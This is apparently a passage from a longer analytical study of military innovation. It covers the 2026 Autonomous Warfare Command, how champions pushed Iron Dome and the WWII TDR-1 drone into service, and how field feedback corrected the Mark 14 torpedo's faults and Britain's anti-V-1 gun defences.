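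The Predator never reached the fourth date, when a tool is permitted to act without approval of each action. A person fired every missile until the Air Force retired the aircraft in 2018. It was allowed to do little on its own beyond flying a preset route if it lost its radio link. The case is therefore about accepting an aircraft with nobody aboard, and the dispute over strikes was about which person would approve them. Identity did affect one small piece of automation, takeoff and landing. The Army's later version, the Gray Eagle, took off and landed by itself while enlisted operators supervised, whereas Air Force pilots landed their Predators by hand and crashed a fair number of them.

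### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new headquarters that would buy drones and robots and spread them across all the services. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a four-star officer is to lead the headquarters, which is to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers that the Army or Navy has over its own equipment and people. An interim team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare for the headquarters. Owen West, who came from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead the team.

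Hegseth's stated reasons for adopting drones draw on the idea of military revolutions. He called drones and autonomous systems "the most consequential battlefield innovation of this generation" in *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, a memo from the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) that created a separate post to manage drone programmes. He complained in the memo that adversaries make millions of unmanned systems a year while the United States has been slow to field them at scale. At Quantico he said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, not the superiority of any one type of drone. He also wants cheap drones to "flip the cost exchange", so that an enemy spends more on stopping a weapon than the United States spends on building it. He argues mostly from speed and cost, and much less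 from keeping soldiers out of danger.

The project's name is part of the argument. Hegseth told the audience that at Agincourt in 1415 an outnumbered English army beat armoured Frenchmen with a new technology, the longbow. Schneider and Macdonald observe that champions often use a compelling analogy to attach a weapon to familiar ideas. The history weakens this analogy, because the longbow was not new, having already won the English the battle of Crécy in 1346, and France went on to win the Hundred Years' War despite losing at Agincourt.

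West and Strasiser published an open letter in October. According to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), they want to measure success by how quickly a problem at the front gets a fielded, scalable solution, and they warn that "urgency does not excuse imprecision." Speed is a sensible measure if slow buying is the problem, as it often has been. But it could make the programme look successful before anyone knows whether the drones are any good, and at that stage leaders start to treat spending as confirmation of their beliefs. The risk depends heavily on how strictly West and Strasiser define a solution.

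Critics expect the command's oversight to be lax. Turse (2026) reports in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* that Hegseth has suggested testing weapons on the battlefield whenever feasible. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told Turse that the command's purpose was to cut out oversight that autonomous systems badly need. A former Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, predicted a financial "fiasco". Turse also sees conflicts of interest in Project Meridian, a companion effort to map the future of warfare. Its directors include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, whose companies sell to the Pentagon, so they will help define the problem that the department then pays to solve. None of this proves that the command will buy bad weapons, and the Pentagon has released few details about it, but the worry about untested weapons is the hardest to dismiss.

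The services responded quickly. A day after the speech, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, ordered the creation of an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command (Demarest, 2026, *Army creates autonomy command amid Hegseth's robo-warfare push*). He also ordered autonomous units in at least six branches, including aviation and armour. Each service is to set up its own component of the new headquarters (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). This may be real enthusiasm, but it also resembles the Air Force's move in 1996 to take charge of the Predator, an aircraft that another service wanted.

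Congress has also shown some interest. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a four-star command for robot warfare into its version of the annual defence bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). But start-up money depends on a separate budget bill that may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*). Cancian (2026) reviewed Hegseth's whole package of initiatives in *Reshaping Defense* and found that some have support in both parties, some face opposition, and all have a long process ahead.

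West and Strasiser set out a timetable on 30 November in a one-page memo, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained:

- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the forces and direct the services to set up career fields in robotics
- by 31 December, confer with Congress on the command's powers over purchasing and its service-like authorities
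- by 7 January 2027, send President Trump a nominee for commander
- by 1 October 2027, have the command ready for initial operations.

The memo describes the mission as building and sustaining "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". That wording could describe either a remotely piloted aircraft like the Predator or a drone that picks its own targets, so it doesn't show how much authority the machines will get.

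According to Vincent, a unified command of this kind must be authorized by law. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." That might be enough to open a headquarters, but without a new law the command would probably have to rely on the services for much of its money and people. Hegseth wants the command partly because he thinks the services have moved too slowly.

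## How internal champions get untested tools into use

A champion is a person inside an organization who pushes a tool into use against resistance. A minister can favour a class of weapons, but someone lower down usually has to get a particular one working. Delmar Fahrney, a naval officer, championed an American assault drone in the Second World War. Brigadier General Daniel Gold championed Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence, and Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, championed the Pentagon's Project Maven. Gold broke his ministry's rules and won a national prize. The Navy cancelled Fahrney's drones less than three weeks before they first hit an enemy target in combat.

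### What a champion does

A colonel who wants the army to use a robot that finds buried mines has about six things to do, in no fixed order.

1. Define a problem that the organization already feels. If mines killed soldiers last month, generals will listen. If the army hasn't met a minefield in years, even an excellent robot looks like an expense.
2. Find money outside the normal budget. Armies plan their spending years ahead, and a tool that nobody has asked for has no place in the plan. The colonel needs a fund with loose rules, or a manufacturer willing to share the cost. This usually pays for a prototype, and the project dies there if nobody has arranged the much larger sum for production.
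3. Stage a demonstration. The conditions have to be realistic enough for sceptics to accept the result. Finding ten mines in dry sand won't persuade an officer who fights in mud.
4. Win a senior patron who can overrule objections. Posen's mavericks needed politicians for this reason. The protection lasts only as long as the patron's interest, or job.
5. Find a willing first user, meaning a unit that will put up with breakdowns. The armed Predator still lacked one in the summer of 2001, months after its successful test.
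6. Bend procedure, usually by starting work before all the approvals arrive. This takes vague rules or forgiving superiors. The danger is that the skipped check was the one that would have found the fault.

### Iron Dome

Palestinian groups began firing Qassams, crude short-range rockets, at Israeli towns in 2001. Four hit Sderot on 28 June 2004. That October, the deputy chief of staff, Dan Halutz, asked the defence ministry's weapons research administration for a way to shoot the rockets down. Gold ran research and development there. Much of what is known about the next three years comes from an audit by the State Comptroller of Israel (2009), *The Decision-Making Process for Developing and Acquiring Active Defence Systems against Rockets*.

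Gold recalled in Israel Hayom's *The gray matter behind the Iron Dome* that his team considered 24 ideas and rejected them all. It then put together its own system from a missile by the state-owned arms company Rafael, a radar by Israel Aerospace Industries, and control software by a little-known firm called mPrest. On 3 August 2005 Gold approved a programme that covered everything from research to buying the finished system, with the stages overlapping to save time. Ministry rules let the administration approve only the preliminary work. Full development needed approval from the chief of staff and the defence minister, and a project this large also needed the government's approval, but none of them had agreed to it.

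Gold funded the project with what he called "a serious chunk" of a general development budget, and Rafael matched that amount. He promised Rafael that much larger funding would follow within a year or two. He also asked private investors to set aside a few tens of millions of dollars, without telling them what the product was, but never needed their money.

The problem then became much harder for Israel's leaders to ignore. In the summer of 2006 the Lebanese militia Hezbollah fired more than 4,000 rockets, and about a million people fled south, according to AFP's *Israel government rapped over rocket shield delays* (2009). On 27 August the defence minister, Amir Peretz, who lived in Sderot, called Iron Dome the most important project of the moment. At the same meeting Moshe Kaplinsky, who had succeeded Halutz as deputy, warned that such decisions came very easily after a month in shelters.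 In November the administration told Rafael to start full development, five months before the ministry placed an order.

At a meeting on 1 February 2007, the army's leaders asked Peretz to wait until April or May, when they would have settled their requirements. They saw interception as a supplement to attacking the launchers, and they didn't want to pay for it out of the existing defence budget. Peretz chose Iron Dome at the meeting. Three days later Prime Minister Ehud Olmert agreed and said the work could not wait another day. The ministry signed a contract with Rafael in April. In June the new chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, refused to approve the project because it had no source of funding, but he changed his mind in September. A committee of ministers approved it in December, eight months after the contract.

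Iron Dome first intercepted rockets in a test in July 2009 and first shot one down in combat on 7 April 2011, near Ashkelon. Its use was routine by the war of November 2012, when Israel claimed 421 interceptions.

The fourth date is harder to give because it is not publicly known when, or whether, the crews supervising the batteries were first allowed to let them fire without approving each launch. The radar tracks a rocket, and the computer works out where it will land. The system picks out rockets heading for populated areas and leaves the rest to fall on open ground, as The Jerusalem Post described while it was still in development. Even a crew that approves every launch relies heavily on the computer, because the crew has only seconds to notice that a rocket has been wrongly marked as harmless.

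### The Comptroller's findings

Besides missing signatures, State Comptroller Micha Lindenstrauss found that the air force had still not written an operational requirement by July 2008, when development was well advanced. This document sets out what a weapon must be able to do. The army replied that it was writing one, based mainly on the existing technical specification. Lindenstrauss considered this backwards because the army was using a description of the product to define the need.

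The gap affected the contract. The air force wanted to stop rockets fired from short, medium and long range, but for some ranges the contract allowed reduced performance, at whatever level development achieved. Rafael later said the system would perform fully at those ranges too. The estimated cost rose by about 40% in eight months. The administration blamed changes and additions the air force had asked for. That explanation rather supports Lindenstrauss, because a requirement written in time would have included many of them.

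The army's systems analysts had advised in February 2006 that the administration should either stop work on intercepting Qassams or put it through an orderly review. The administration continued the work. Lindenstrauss, who did not examine the engineering, praised its determination and found that it had compared Iron Dome with a rival laser system in an orderly way.

The Defense Ministry called the audit "a badge of honor". In a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it attributed the shortcomings to a "bold ambition" to help people in the field as soon as possible, even if that meant skipping some analyses and cost-benefit checks. The army told Israel National News that it sometimes has to act quickly and seek approval afterwards. Gold has always denied taking a shortcut. He says he merged research with the start of development, and that the rules on this were "a gray area".

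### Does success vindicate skipping the checks?

The dates support the ministry's case, though not quite for the reason it gave. If Peretz had waited until April or May, as the army asked, the delay would have been at most a few weeks, since the ministry signed the contract only in mid-April. But the army missed its own deadline, and its analysis was still unfinished in July 2008. Waiting for it would have meant a delay of at least 15 months. The first interception would probably have slipped to the summer of 2012 or later, leaving little time to build up a defence before the war that November.

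The project fell behind schedule even though its stages overlapped. The plan Peretz approved promised a first system about two and a half years after the contract, by late 2009, but the first battery reached the field in March 2011. That was still fast for such a weapon, which Gold said usually takes 15 years.

Starting production before development was finished was also a gamble. The head of the administration, Shmuel Keren, told Peretz in 2006 that if development ran into trouble after production had begun, the money spent on production would be wasted. The missile worked, but one success is little evidence of how often such gambles succeed. Gold's team received the Israel Defense Prize in 2012. Newspapers seldom profile officers who take the same shortcut with a missile that doesn't work, and this selection problem affects the whole history of military innovation.

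Some of the skipped work was on how to divide money between interceptors, shelters and attacks on launchers. Nobody had finished it, and the committee that compared the rival systems assumed from the start that Israel needed to intercept rockets. A successful interception can show that a system works, but not whether the money was divided well. In July 2007 the ministry's director-general said that a more orderly plan might have reduced the billions of shekels going into shelters for Sderot.

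Success justifies some of the breaches better than others. Starting early was reasonable when rockets were landing and a failed interceptor would mostly have wasted money. The meeting of 4 February 2007 is much harder to defend. Nobody from the army told Olmert that its staff work was incomplete, though he could have known this and still given his approval that afternoon.

### How well does Iron Dome work?

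All of this assumes that Iron Dome was a success, but people have argued for years about how successful it was. Israel claimed to have intercepted 85% of the rockets it engaged in 2012 and 92% in 2014, when it counted 735 interceptions, according to The Conversation's *As missiles fly, a look at Israel's Iron Dome interceptor*. Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at MIT, and two colleagues put the 2012 figure at 5%, according to Shapir, an analyst at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies.

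Postol argues that an interceptor can break up a rocket without detonating its warhead, which then falls and explodes anyway. A real success should therefore show two explosions, and he could not find the second one in videos of interceptions. Bellingcat's *Don't Doubt the Iron Dome* (2016) answers that the explosions come a few thousandths of a second apart, too close together for poor-quality video to separate. This is a strong reply to Postol's 5% figure, but it also means the videos can't confirm Israel's. According to JTA's *Iron Dome ineffective, says MIT scientist* (2014), Postol credited shelters and warning sirens for the low casualties and said Israel would release its data if the claims were true.

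The reported rate also depends on which rockets are counted. Suppose 100 rockets are heading for towns, but only 75 of them for towns that a battery protects. If the batteries hit 69, the army can report a rate of 92%, though 31 rockets still land on towns. If the computer mistakenly fires at a rocket that would have landed in a field, a hit raises the rate without protecting anyone. INFORMS, a society for operations research, published a summary of a study suggesting that such errors partly explain the gap between supporters and critics.

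Damage on the ground is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the army's count. The National Interest's *Iron Dome* compares damage claims per rocket across four conflicts, adjusted for warhead size, and finds 4.4 and 3.9 in the first two, 4.3 in 2012 and 1.5 in 2014. It estimates that Iron Dome stopped 59% to 75% of all threatening rockets in 2014, which is consistent with a rate of 92% in defended areas. It also estimates that the system prevented three to six deaths and 120 to 250 injuries.

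Iron Dome probably worked well in 2014 and may have made little difference in 2012. If that is right, the months Gold saved added little protection in the first war where they could have mattered, although his engineers may have learned things in 2012 that helped two years later. A high interception rate against small attacks also would not carry over to a large one. The study that INFORMS summarizes found that losses grow slowly as salvos get bigger, then climb drastically.

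Outsiders still can't check the official figures. The comptroller's office completed its *Audit of Aerial Defense in the Defense Establishment* (2025) last December but withheld it from parliament and the public after consulting security officials.

### The drone that hit its targets

Fahrney proposed remotely controlled attack aircraft to the US Navy in 1936. According to Plane Historia, he got his demonstration in April 1942, when an operator eight miles away used a television picture to guide a drone attack on the destroyer Aaron Ward and scored a hit as the ship took evasive action. By March 1943 the Navy was planning to order up to 2,000 assault drones.

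The aircraft was the TDR-1, built of pressed wood from the piano maker Wurlitzer over a metal frame from the bicycle maker Schwinn. A camera in the nose sent pictures to a bomber flying nearby, where a pilot steered the drone by radio, so the drone had hardly any autonomy. Technical problems and low priority caused delays, and the Navy cut the order to about 300, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. The first combat unit was supposed to support the invasion of the Marshall Islands, but the Marines landed well ahead of schedule, without it.

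The unit reached the Solomon Islands in June 1944. On 30 July it flew four drones at a beached Japanese freighter. Three hit the ship, but only two exploded, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The First Drone Strike—in 1944*. The Navy ended the programme on 8 September. According to Influence of History's *Navy Assault Drones (1936-1944)* (2018), the unit obtained a 30-day extension, so the combat trial began on 27 September, too late to inform the decision to end the programme.

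The unit used 46 drones in a month against gun positions, bridges, caves and a lighthouse, and lost 15 of them before they reached their targets. The number of hits is uncertain. The *Directory* gives 18, while Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and atomic bombs* gives 29. Naval History and Heritage Command's *TDR-1 Edna III* gives 31 hits from 50 drones, probably by adding July's four drones and two effective hits to the 46 drones and 29 hits. The lower figures may leave out near misses. On the first day, one drone disappeared at sea, another crashed 30 yards from a gun position without exploding, a third probably hit, and the fourth exploded on the target. That day's count could be anywhere from one to three hits, depending on how strictly a hit is defined.

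The Bureau of Aeronautics, which bought the Navy's aircraft, persuaded Admiral Ernest King that the fleet did not need the drone. The *Directory* cites delays and mediocre results, which must have come from earlier work because the combat trial had not begun. Michigan Tech's history adds that aircraft carriers were already supporting the Pacific campaign successfully with conventional weapons. Smithsonian magazine blames military politics, general scepticism and a dislike of ideas from elsewhere.

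King's decision still looks defensible. The drone hit its targets between 39% and 63% of the time with no American deaths, which is impressive for 1944, but those targets could not move, and the Navy had wanted the drone for attacking ships. The Navy was also winning by then. Fahrney had a demonstration and a willing first user, but he was not solving a problem the admirals felt they had. Gold, by contrast, was working on a problem that grew worse every year, and his minister lived in an area hit by rockets.

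### The hazards of relying on a champion

Champions can become attached to one supplier. Once Rafael had invested its own money, relying on Gold's promise, cancelling would have meant letting down a partner. In January 2007 a senior army planner complained that he could not compare the options because the officials presenting them had analysed Iron Dome in depth and the others only very partially. The laser, however, was fairly considered, and the National Security Council, which reviewed that choice from outside the ministry, called the administration's process thorough.

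A land version of the Phalanx, the gun that stood idle on the USS Stark, fared worse. Lindenstrauss noted that it was the most mature system available for protecting single sites such as power stations, yet officials were still gathering data on it nearly three years after the air force began to study it. They had real objections to using it in Sderot, including safety and cost, but a champion's support for one system can also keep a more modest stopgap from being adopted.

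Champions also choose what their superiors hear. Gold told Israel Hayom that he never had any doubts, and someone that certain is poorly placed to pass on other people's doubts. The army did have doubts, but it also kept quiet about them in front of Olmert. Favorable figures can sustain funding long after a tool enters service. *This Scientist Explains Why Israel's Iron Dome Is Overrated* (Tucker, 2014) reports that in July 2014, while Postol was disputing Israel's claimed interception rate of 90%, a US Senate panel voted $351.9 million for Iron Dome, nearly double the Pentagon's original request.

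Finally, a project can collapse when its champion leaves. Neither programme ended that way, but Iron Dome was at risk for about two years. Three or four people and a lieutenant colonel ran it without a written requirement or a formal programme office. If Gold had changed jobs in 2006, his successor would have inherited an unauthorized project and a supplier expecting to be paid. Peretz, the project's patron, did lose his post in June 2007. His replacement, Ehud Barak, could have dropped the project but approved it within weeks. By then Rafael had a signed contract.

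## How combat reports corrected, or failed to correct, weapons in the Second World War

A champion can get a tool into service, but some of its faults appear only in combat. Correcting them depends on field feedback, meaning reports of how the tool performs in real use and the route those reports take to people who can change it. Someone has to observe and record an event, others have to believe the record and pass it to a person with authority, and that person has to act.

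A faulty torpedo gets corrected only if five steps all succeed. When a submarine captain fires at a ship and nothing explodes, the captain has to recognize that the torpedo was at fault and not the aim, and say so in writing. The staff at the base have to believe the report and tell the office that designs torpedoes, which has to change something. If each step works four times in five, independently of the others, only about a third of such failures lead to a correction (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice, one failed step causes others to fail. In 1942 some American captains secretly altered their torpedoes and doctored their patrol reports to hide it, because their superiors would not accept that the weapon was faulty.

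### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the main torpedo of American submarines when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. A steam turbine drove it at up to 46 knots, a gyroscope steered it, and another mechanism controlled its depth. Its trigger, the Mark 6 exploder, could set off the warhead magnetically as the torpedo passed beneath a steel hull, or by contact when it struck one. Nobody could recall the torpedo after launch, so it ran without human control in both practice and combat.

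The Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, designed, built and tested the torpedo for the Bureau of Ordnance, the office responsible for naval armament. Each torpedo cost more than $10,000 when a new car cost $700, according to The Strategy Bridge's *Fire One, Fire Ten*, so the Navy avoided tests that would destroy one. For practice shots, crews fitted a water-filled head that emptied at the end of the run so the torpedo would float and they could recover it. They also set it to pass under the target ship. The Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* points out that such shots tested neither the warhead nor the exploder. The shots also didn't show how far under the target the torpedo had gone.

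### The depth fault

The Mark 14 ran about ten feet too deep. Its depth control measured water pressure through an opening in the torpedo's skin, but the flow of water past a moving torpedo changes that pressure. According to a technical history from the Naval Submarine League, the extra pressure on a torpedo's nose grows with the square of its speed, from the equivalent of 39 feet of seawater at 30 knots to 88 feet at 45 knots. On the tapering tail, where the designers had put the opening, the flow lowered the pressure instead, so the mechanism registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down. Live warheads were also heavier than practice heads, which made the error worse.

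Engineers at Newport checked a torpedo's depth with a recorder that, like the torpedo's own depth control, measured water pressure. The flow of water past the torpedo lowered the pressure at both instruments by almost the same amount, so their readings agreed and the engineers trusted both. The engineers occasionally fired torpedoes through nets as an independent check, but they discounted the nets when the results disagreed with the recorder, according to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the Bureau's official history. In 1938 half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California failed, and many came up from 90 feet of water with mud on their heads. The officer whom the Bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of rough handling and poor maintenance than to the mud.

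Newport's tests in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet deep, but nobody told the submarine commands. After complaints from war patrols and further tests, the Bureau's chief, Rear Admiral William Blandy, reported a four-foot error in a letter of 30 March 1942. A general notice followed on 29 April, but the four-foot figure was still far too low.

Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of the submarines based in western Australia, measured the torpedoes' depth error himself. On 20 June 1942 the submarine Skipjack fired a torpedo, set to run at ten feet, at a fishing net 850 yards away, and it cut a hole 25 feet down. After further shots, the average error was about 11 feet. The Naval Submarine League notes that Lockwood had no specific approval from the Bureau for these tests and was risking his career.

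By then submarines had fired more than 800 torpedoes in the war, about a year's production, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*. The Bureau criticized Lockwood's method and gave way only after Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, intervened. On 1 August it told the fleet about the ten-foot error, so captains could compensate by setting their torpedoes shallower. The Navy began moving the pressure opening in the second half of 1943.

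### The magnetic trigger

Warships of the period had protection along their sides but little underneath, so an explosion below the keel could break it. The Mark 6 exploder detected the distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. As the torpedo crossed the distortion, the changing field produced a voltage in a coil, and the amplified voltage released the firing pin.

This worked best where the Earth's field points steeply downward, as it does at Newport. Near the equator the field is almost horizontal, and the part of the distortion that the coil detected was not strongest directly below the keel. A setting that worked at Newport could therefore make the warhead explode in the wrong place in the Pacific.

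Newport fired only two live torpedoes with this exploder before the war, both in 1926 at an old submarine. One passed under the submarine without exploding and the other sank it, according to The Submarine Review's *A New Perspective*, which describes photographs of both shots. The Bureau's history mentions only the success and attributes it to the first shot. The Navy later ran about a hundred instrumented shots near the equator, but without live warheads.

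In 1939 the Newport torpedo station reported that the exploder was going off early for no known reason. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and told the Bureau of Ordnance that the station's engineers were not testing it properly. The Bureau ordered changes, but they were inadequate. It also kept the device so secret that the fleet received none until the summer of 1941, so captains went to war with almost no experience of how it behaved.

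### How each fault hid the next

Early in 1942 the Bureau suggested setting magnetic torpedoes to run 10 feet below the enemy's keel. Because of the depth error, they ran 20 feet below it, often too far for the trigger to respond, and the captain saw what looked like a miss. Other torpedoes were aimed at the sides of ships but ran underneath, where the magnetic trigger set them off. These explosions damaged the ships, so the torpedoes seemed to be working properly.

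Once captains corrected the depth, torpedoes entered a ship's magnetic field before reaching its hull, and some exploded as much as 50 feet short. Through a periscope this could look like a hit. In April 1943 the submarine Tunny fired ten torpedoes at a group of Japanese aircraft carriers, and its crew heard seven explosions. Intelligence later indicated that all seven had been premature. Captains believed that about 10% of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau, working from combat reports, put the figure at 2% or less. Over a thousand shots, that difference would be easy to detect if people agreed on what to count, but they could not agree because nobody was sure which explosions had been hits.

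On 24 June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to disable the magnetic feature. *Torpedoes* dates the order a month later, but the other histories agree on June. Nimitz had no authority over the submarines in the Southwest Pacific. Their commander, Rear Admiral Ralph Christie, had helped develop the exploder and kept the magnetic feature in use until December.

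With the magnetic feature disabled, the torpedo depended on its contact trigger, which was also faulty. The trigger's firing pin moved at right angles to the torpedo's direction of travel. When the torpedo hit a ship squarely, the sudden stop jammed the pin against its guides or bent them. An earlier exploder with the same contact mechanism had worked at 33.5 knots, but at 46.3 knots the forces were almost twice as great. A glancing hit was gentler, so it was more likely to set off the warhead than the square hit that crews aimed for.

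On 24 July 1943, Lieutenant Commander Dan Daspit of the submarine Tinosa found Japan's largest tanker, the 19,000-ton Tonan Maru No. 3. His first six torpedoes left it stationary. He then fired nine more, one at a time, and according to the Submarine Force Museum, all nine hit without exploding. One bounced off and out of the water. "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this," Daspit wrote in his patrol report. He took his one remaining torpedo back to Pearl Harbor, where inspectors found nothing wrong with it.

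Lockwood, who now commanded all the submarines at Pearl Harbor, again ordered tests. Commander Swede Momsen fired three live torpedoes at a Hawaiian cliff, and one failed to explode. Others then dropped dummy warheads with working exploders from a crane onto steel plates. The drop must have been 90 feet, not the 900 feet that *Torpedoes* gives, because an object that falls 90 feet lands at about 45 knots, nearly the torpedo's speed. About 70% of the exploders failed when they hit squarely, and half as many failed when they hit at an angle. The Bureau got the same result by firing at armour plate in Chesapeake Bay. Pearl Harbor's workshops made the pin lighter, the Bureau added a stronger spring, and on 30 September the Barb was the first submarine to sail with a full load of reliable torpedoes.

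| Fault | Early sign | Clear evidence | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran about ten feet too deep | Destroyer exercise, 1938 | Net tests, June 1942 | Warning to allow for the error, August 1942; new pressure opening from the second half of 1943 |
| Magnetic trigger fired early | Newport's reports, 1939 | Combat reports from August 1942 | Order to disable it, June 1943; Southwest Pacific, December 1943 |
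| Contact trigger failed in square hits | Newport's tests, late 1930s | Tinosa's attack, July 1943, and the drop tests | Lighter pins, September 1943 |

### Blaming the crews

Submariners joked that the Bureau's definition of a dud was "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss." The Bureau had some grounds for doubting them. Some captains reported hits with more than 60% of their torpedoes, while others with the same equipment in the same waters managed less than 10%. Peacetime training had rewarded caution, and the Navy relieved about 30% of its submarine commanders in the first year of combat. Some of them deserved to be relieved, but the defective torpedoes made it hard to tell which ones.

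The fleet's own figures also misled the Bureau. In mid-1943 the submarine command at Pearl Harbor reported nine contact failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired. Captains had claimed 211 ships sunk in 1942, but postwar analysis of Japanese records reduced the total to 109, according to Defense Media Network. If captains were counting early explosions as hits, an honest analyst in Washington would have concluded that the exploders worked.

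That excuses some of the delay, but Newport's engineers could have tested the complaints, and instead they mostly defended the weapon. *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study* (Matthews, 2011) warns that developers who blame operators without a thorough investigation put lives at risk. Blandy eventually agreed that the station had failed. After more than a year and a half of war, he wrote to Newport that much of its current work "could and should have been accomplished years ago." He ordered that no torpedo device should ever again become standard until it had been tested in conditions close to battle.

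*Damn the torpedoes*, a history from Montana State University, uses theories from the sociology of science to argue that this denial was inevitable. The German navy's experience partly supports this, because its torpedoes had nearly the same faults and its shore establishment reacted in much the same way until a court martial convicted four senior officers. But Britain's navy soon gave up on its own magnetic exploder and relied on contact exploders, so denial may be common but isn't inevitable.

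The Bureau had improved versions of the magnetic exploder ready by the autumn of 1943, but submariners no longer trusted it. From April 1944 it received no trials in service, so the fleet's distrust kept the Bureau from learning whether its repairs had worked.

### The defence against the V-1

A trigger that goes off near its target worked much better in the anti-aircraft shells that defended Britain against the V-1 in the summer of 1944. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet that flew a preset course towards London and exploded where it came down. Germany launched the first on 13 June and began a sustained attack two days later. Air Marshal Roderic Hill commanded the defences, which were fighters, a belt of guns on the hills south of London, and a barrage of balloons behind the guns.

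Over the next month the guns destroyed less than a tenth of the bombs they engaged, according to Alexander, in *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*. The V-1 could not dodge, but it usually flew at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, too high for light guns and too low and fast for crews to aim heavy guns by hand. Better equipment, some of it on order since February, began to arrive in late June. It automated most of the work between finding a bomb and destroying it:

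1. An American radar, the SCR-584, tracked the bomb.
2. An electrical predictor, or automatic gun director, calculated where the bomb would be when a shell reached it. At 340 miles an hour a V-1 covers about 5,000 feet in ten seconds, so a gun whose shell took ten seconds to arrive had to aim nearly a mile ahead.
3. Electric motors turned and raised the heavy guns.
4. A proximity fuze, a tiny radio device in the shell, set it off close to the bomb. Crews had to set the older fuzes for an estimated range before firing. A wartime analysis put the new fuze at seven times as lethal.

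People still loaded and fired the guns, but the fuze alone determined when a shell exploded.

Hill and General Frederick Pile, who commanded the guns under him, had hidden the guns in folds of the ground to protect their radar from German jamming, but the hills interfered with the radar and kept the equipment from working at its best. The new fuzes were too dangerous to use over inhabited land. When fighters chased a bomb into the gun belt, the gunners had to hold their fire. Pilots accused gunners of shooting at them, and Hill, who flew 62 sorties against V-1s himself, saw growing distrust between pilots and gunners.

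### Moving the guns

On 10 July Hill decided to ban fighters from the gun belt and asked Air Commodore Geoffrey Ambler, a reservist who ran a Bradford textile mill in peacetime, to write an explanation for the pilots. Pile had just suggested bringing the guns on the coast back to the hills, but while drafting the note Ambler concluded that the hill guns should go to the coast instead. There the radar would have a clear view, shells with proximity fuzes could explode over the sea, and most of the bombs they hit would fall into the water. Robert Watson-Watt, a pioneer of British radar, had studied the problem separately and reached nearly the same answer.

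Ambler put the case to Hill on the morning of 13 July. At a conference that afternoon Pile agreed immediately, and Hill gave the order before it ended, without asking the Air Ministry. In his despatch, published in The Gazette in 1948, he explained that the guns were already his for the defence of London, so he could treat the change as tactical. Work had begun on permanent emplacements in the hills, and he feared that consulting higher authority would take too long. When his immediate superior, Trafford Leigh-Mallory, suggested a trial on a short stretch of coast, Hill replied that half-measures would be worse than useless.

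The heavy guns were in action on the coast by dawn on 17 July, and the move involved 23,000 men and women. The Air Ministry told Hill that he should have asked first and would be personally responsible for the outcome.

After the war others claimed a share of the credit. Pile wrote that his staff had been considering the idea. Duncan Sandys, the minister who chaired the committee on German flying bombs and rockets, said that he and Pile had been pressing Hill, who was reluctant. Alexander found no such proposal in the minutes and thinks the archives support Hill and Ambler. Pile's staff may well have discussed the idea, since one of them had been studying how best to use the new radar and fuzes, but nobody seems to have proposed it to Hill.

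In the first six days after the guns moved, 204 of the 473 bombs that came within reach of the defences got through to London. This was a worse result than the week before, because the fighters' success against the bombs fell by more than the guns' success rose. Before the move, the guns had destroyed about 10% of the bombs they engaged. Over the following weeks, that share rose to 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and then 74%.

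Those percentages leave out bombs that the guns never engaged. The gain for the whole defence was smaller but still substantial. It stopped 42% of all observed bombs before the move and 59% from the move to early September. The fighters' share fell from 31% to 22%, while the guns' share rose from 9% to 32%. New equipment and growing experience account for part of the gain, but the fuzes could not have been used safely before the guns left the hills. On 28 August, 97 bombs approached England and four reached London.

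### Why one correction took weeks and the other nearly two years

Hill's staff knew each day how many bombs had come and what had happened to them, because radar stations and observers tracked the bombs and those that reached London were obvious. On 16 June commanders ordered gun crews inside London to keep firing, but two days later they stopped them because bombs that were hit did not reliably explode in the air. Submarine captains, by contrast, often attacked at night, when it was difficult to judge a target's course or tell whether a torpedo had hit.

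Hill also had the data and the power to act on it, since he received the daily counts and controlled the guns, fighters and balloons. In the American case, Newport held the test records and the Pacific commands held the patrol reports, and each side distrusted the other's evidence. The Strategy Bridge notes that no senior submariner in Washington could speak for the whole force. Lockwood therefore had to persuade an office he did not command.

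Newport was also judging its own work, because from 1923 it had a monopoly on developing and making American torpedoes. The physicist's visit in 1939 shows how much an outsider could find in a week. Watson-Watt was less independent than he seems, since the coastal plan favoured radar, his own invention. Ambler's advice is more credible because he was an airman recommending a plan that helped the Army's guns but hindered his own service's fighters.

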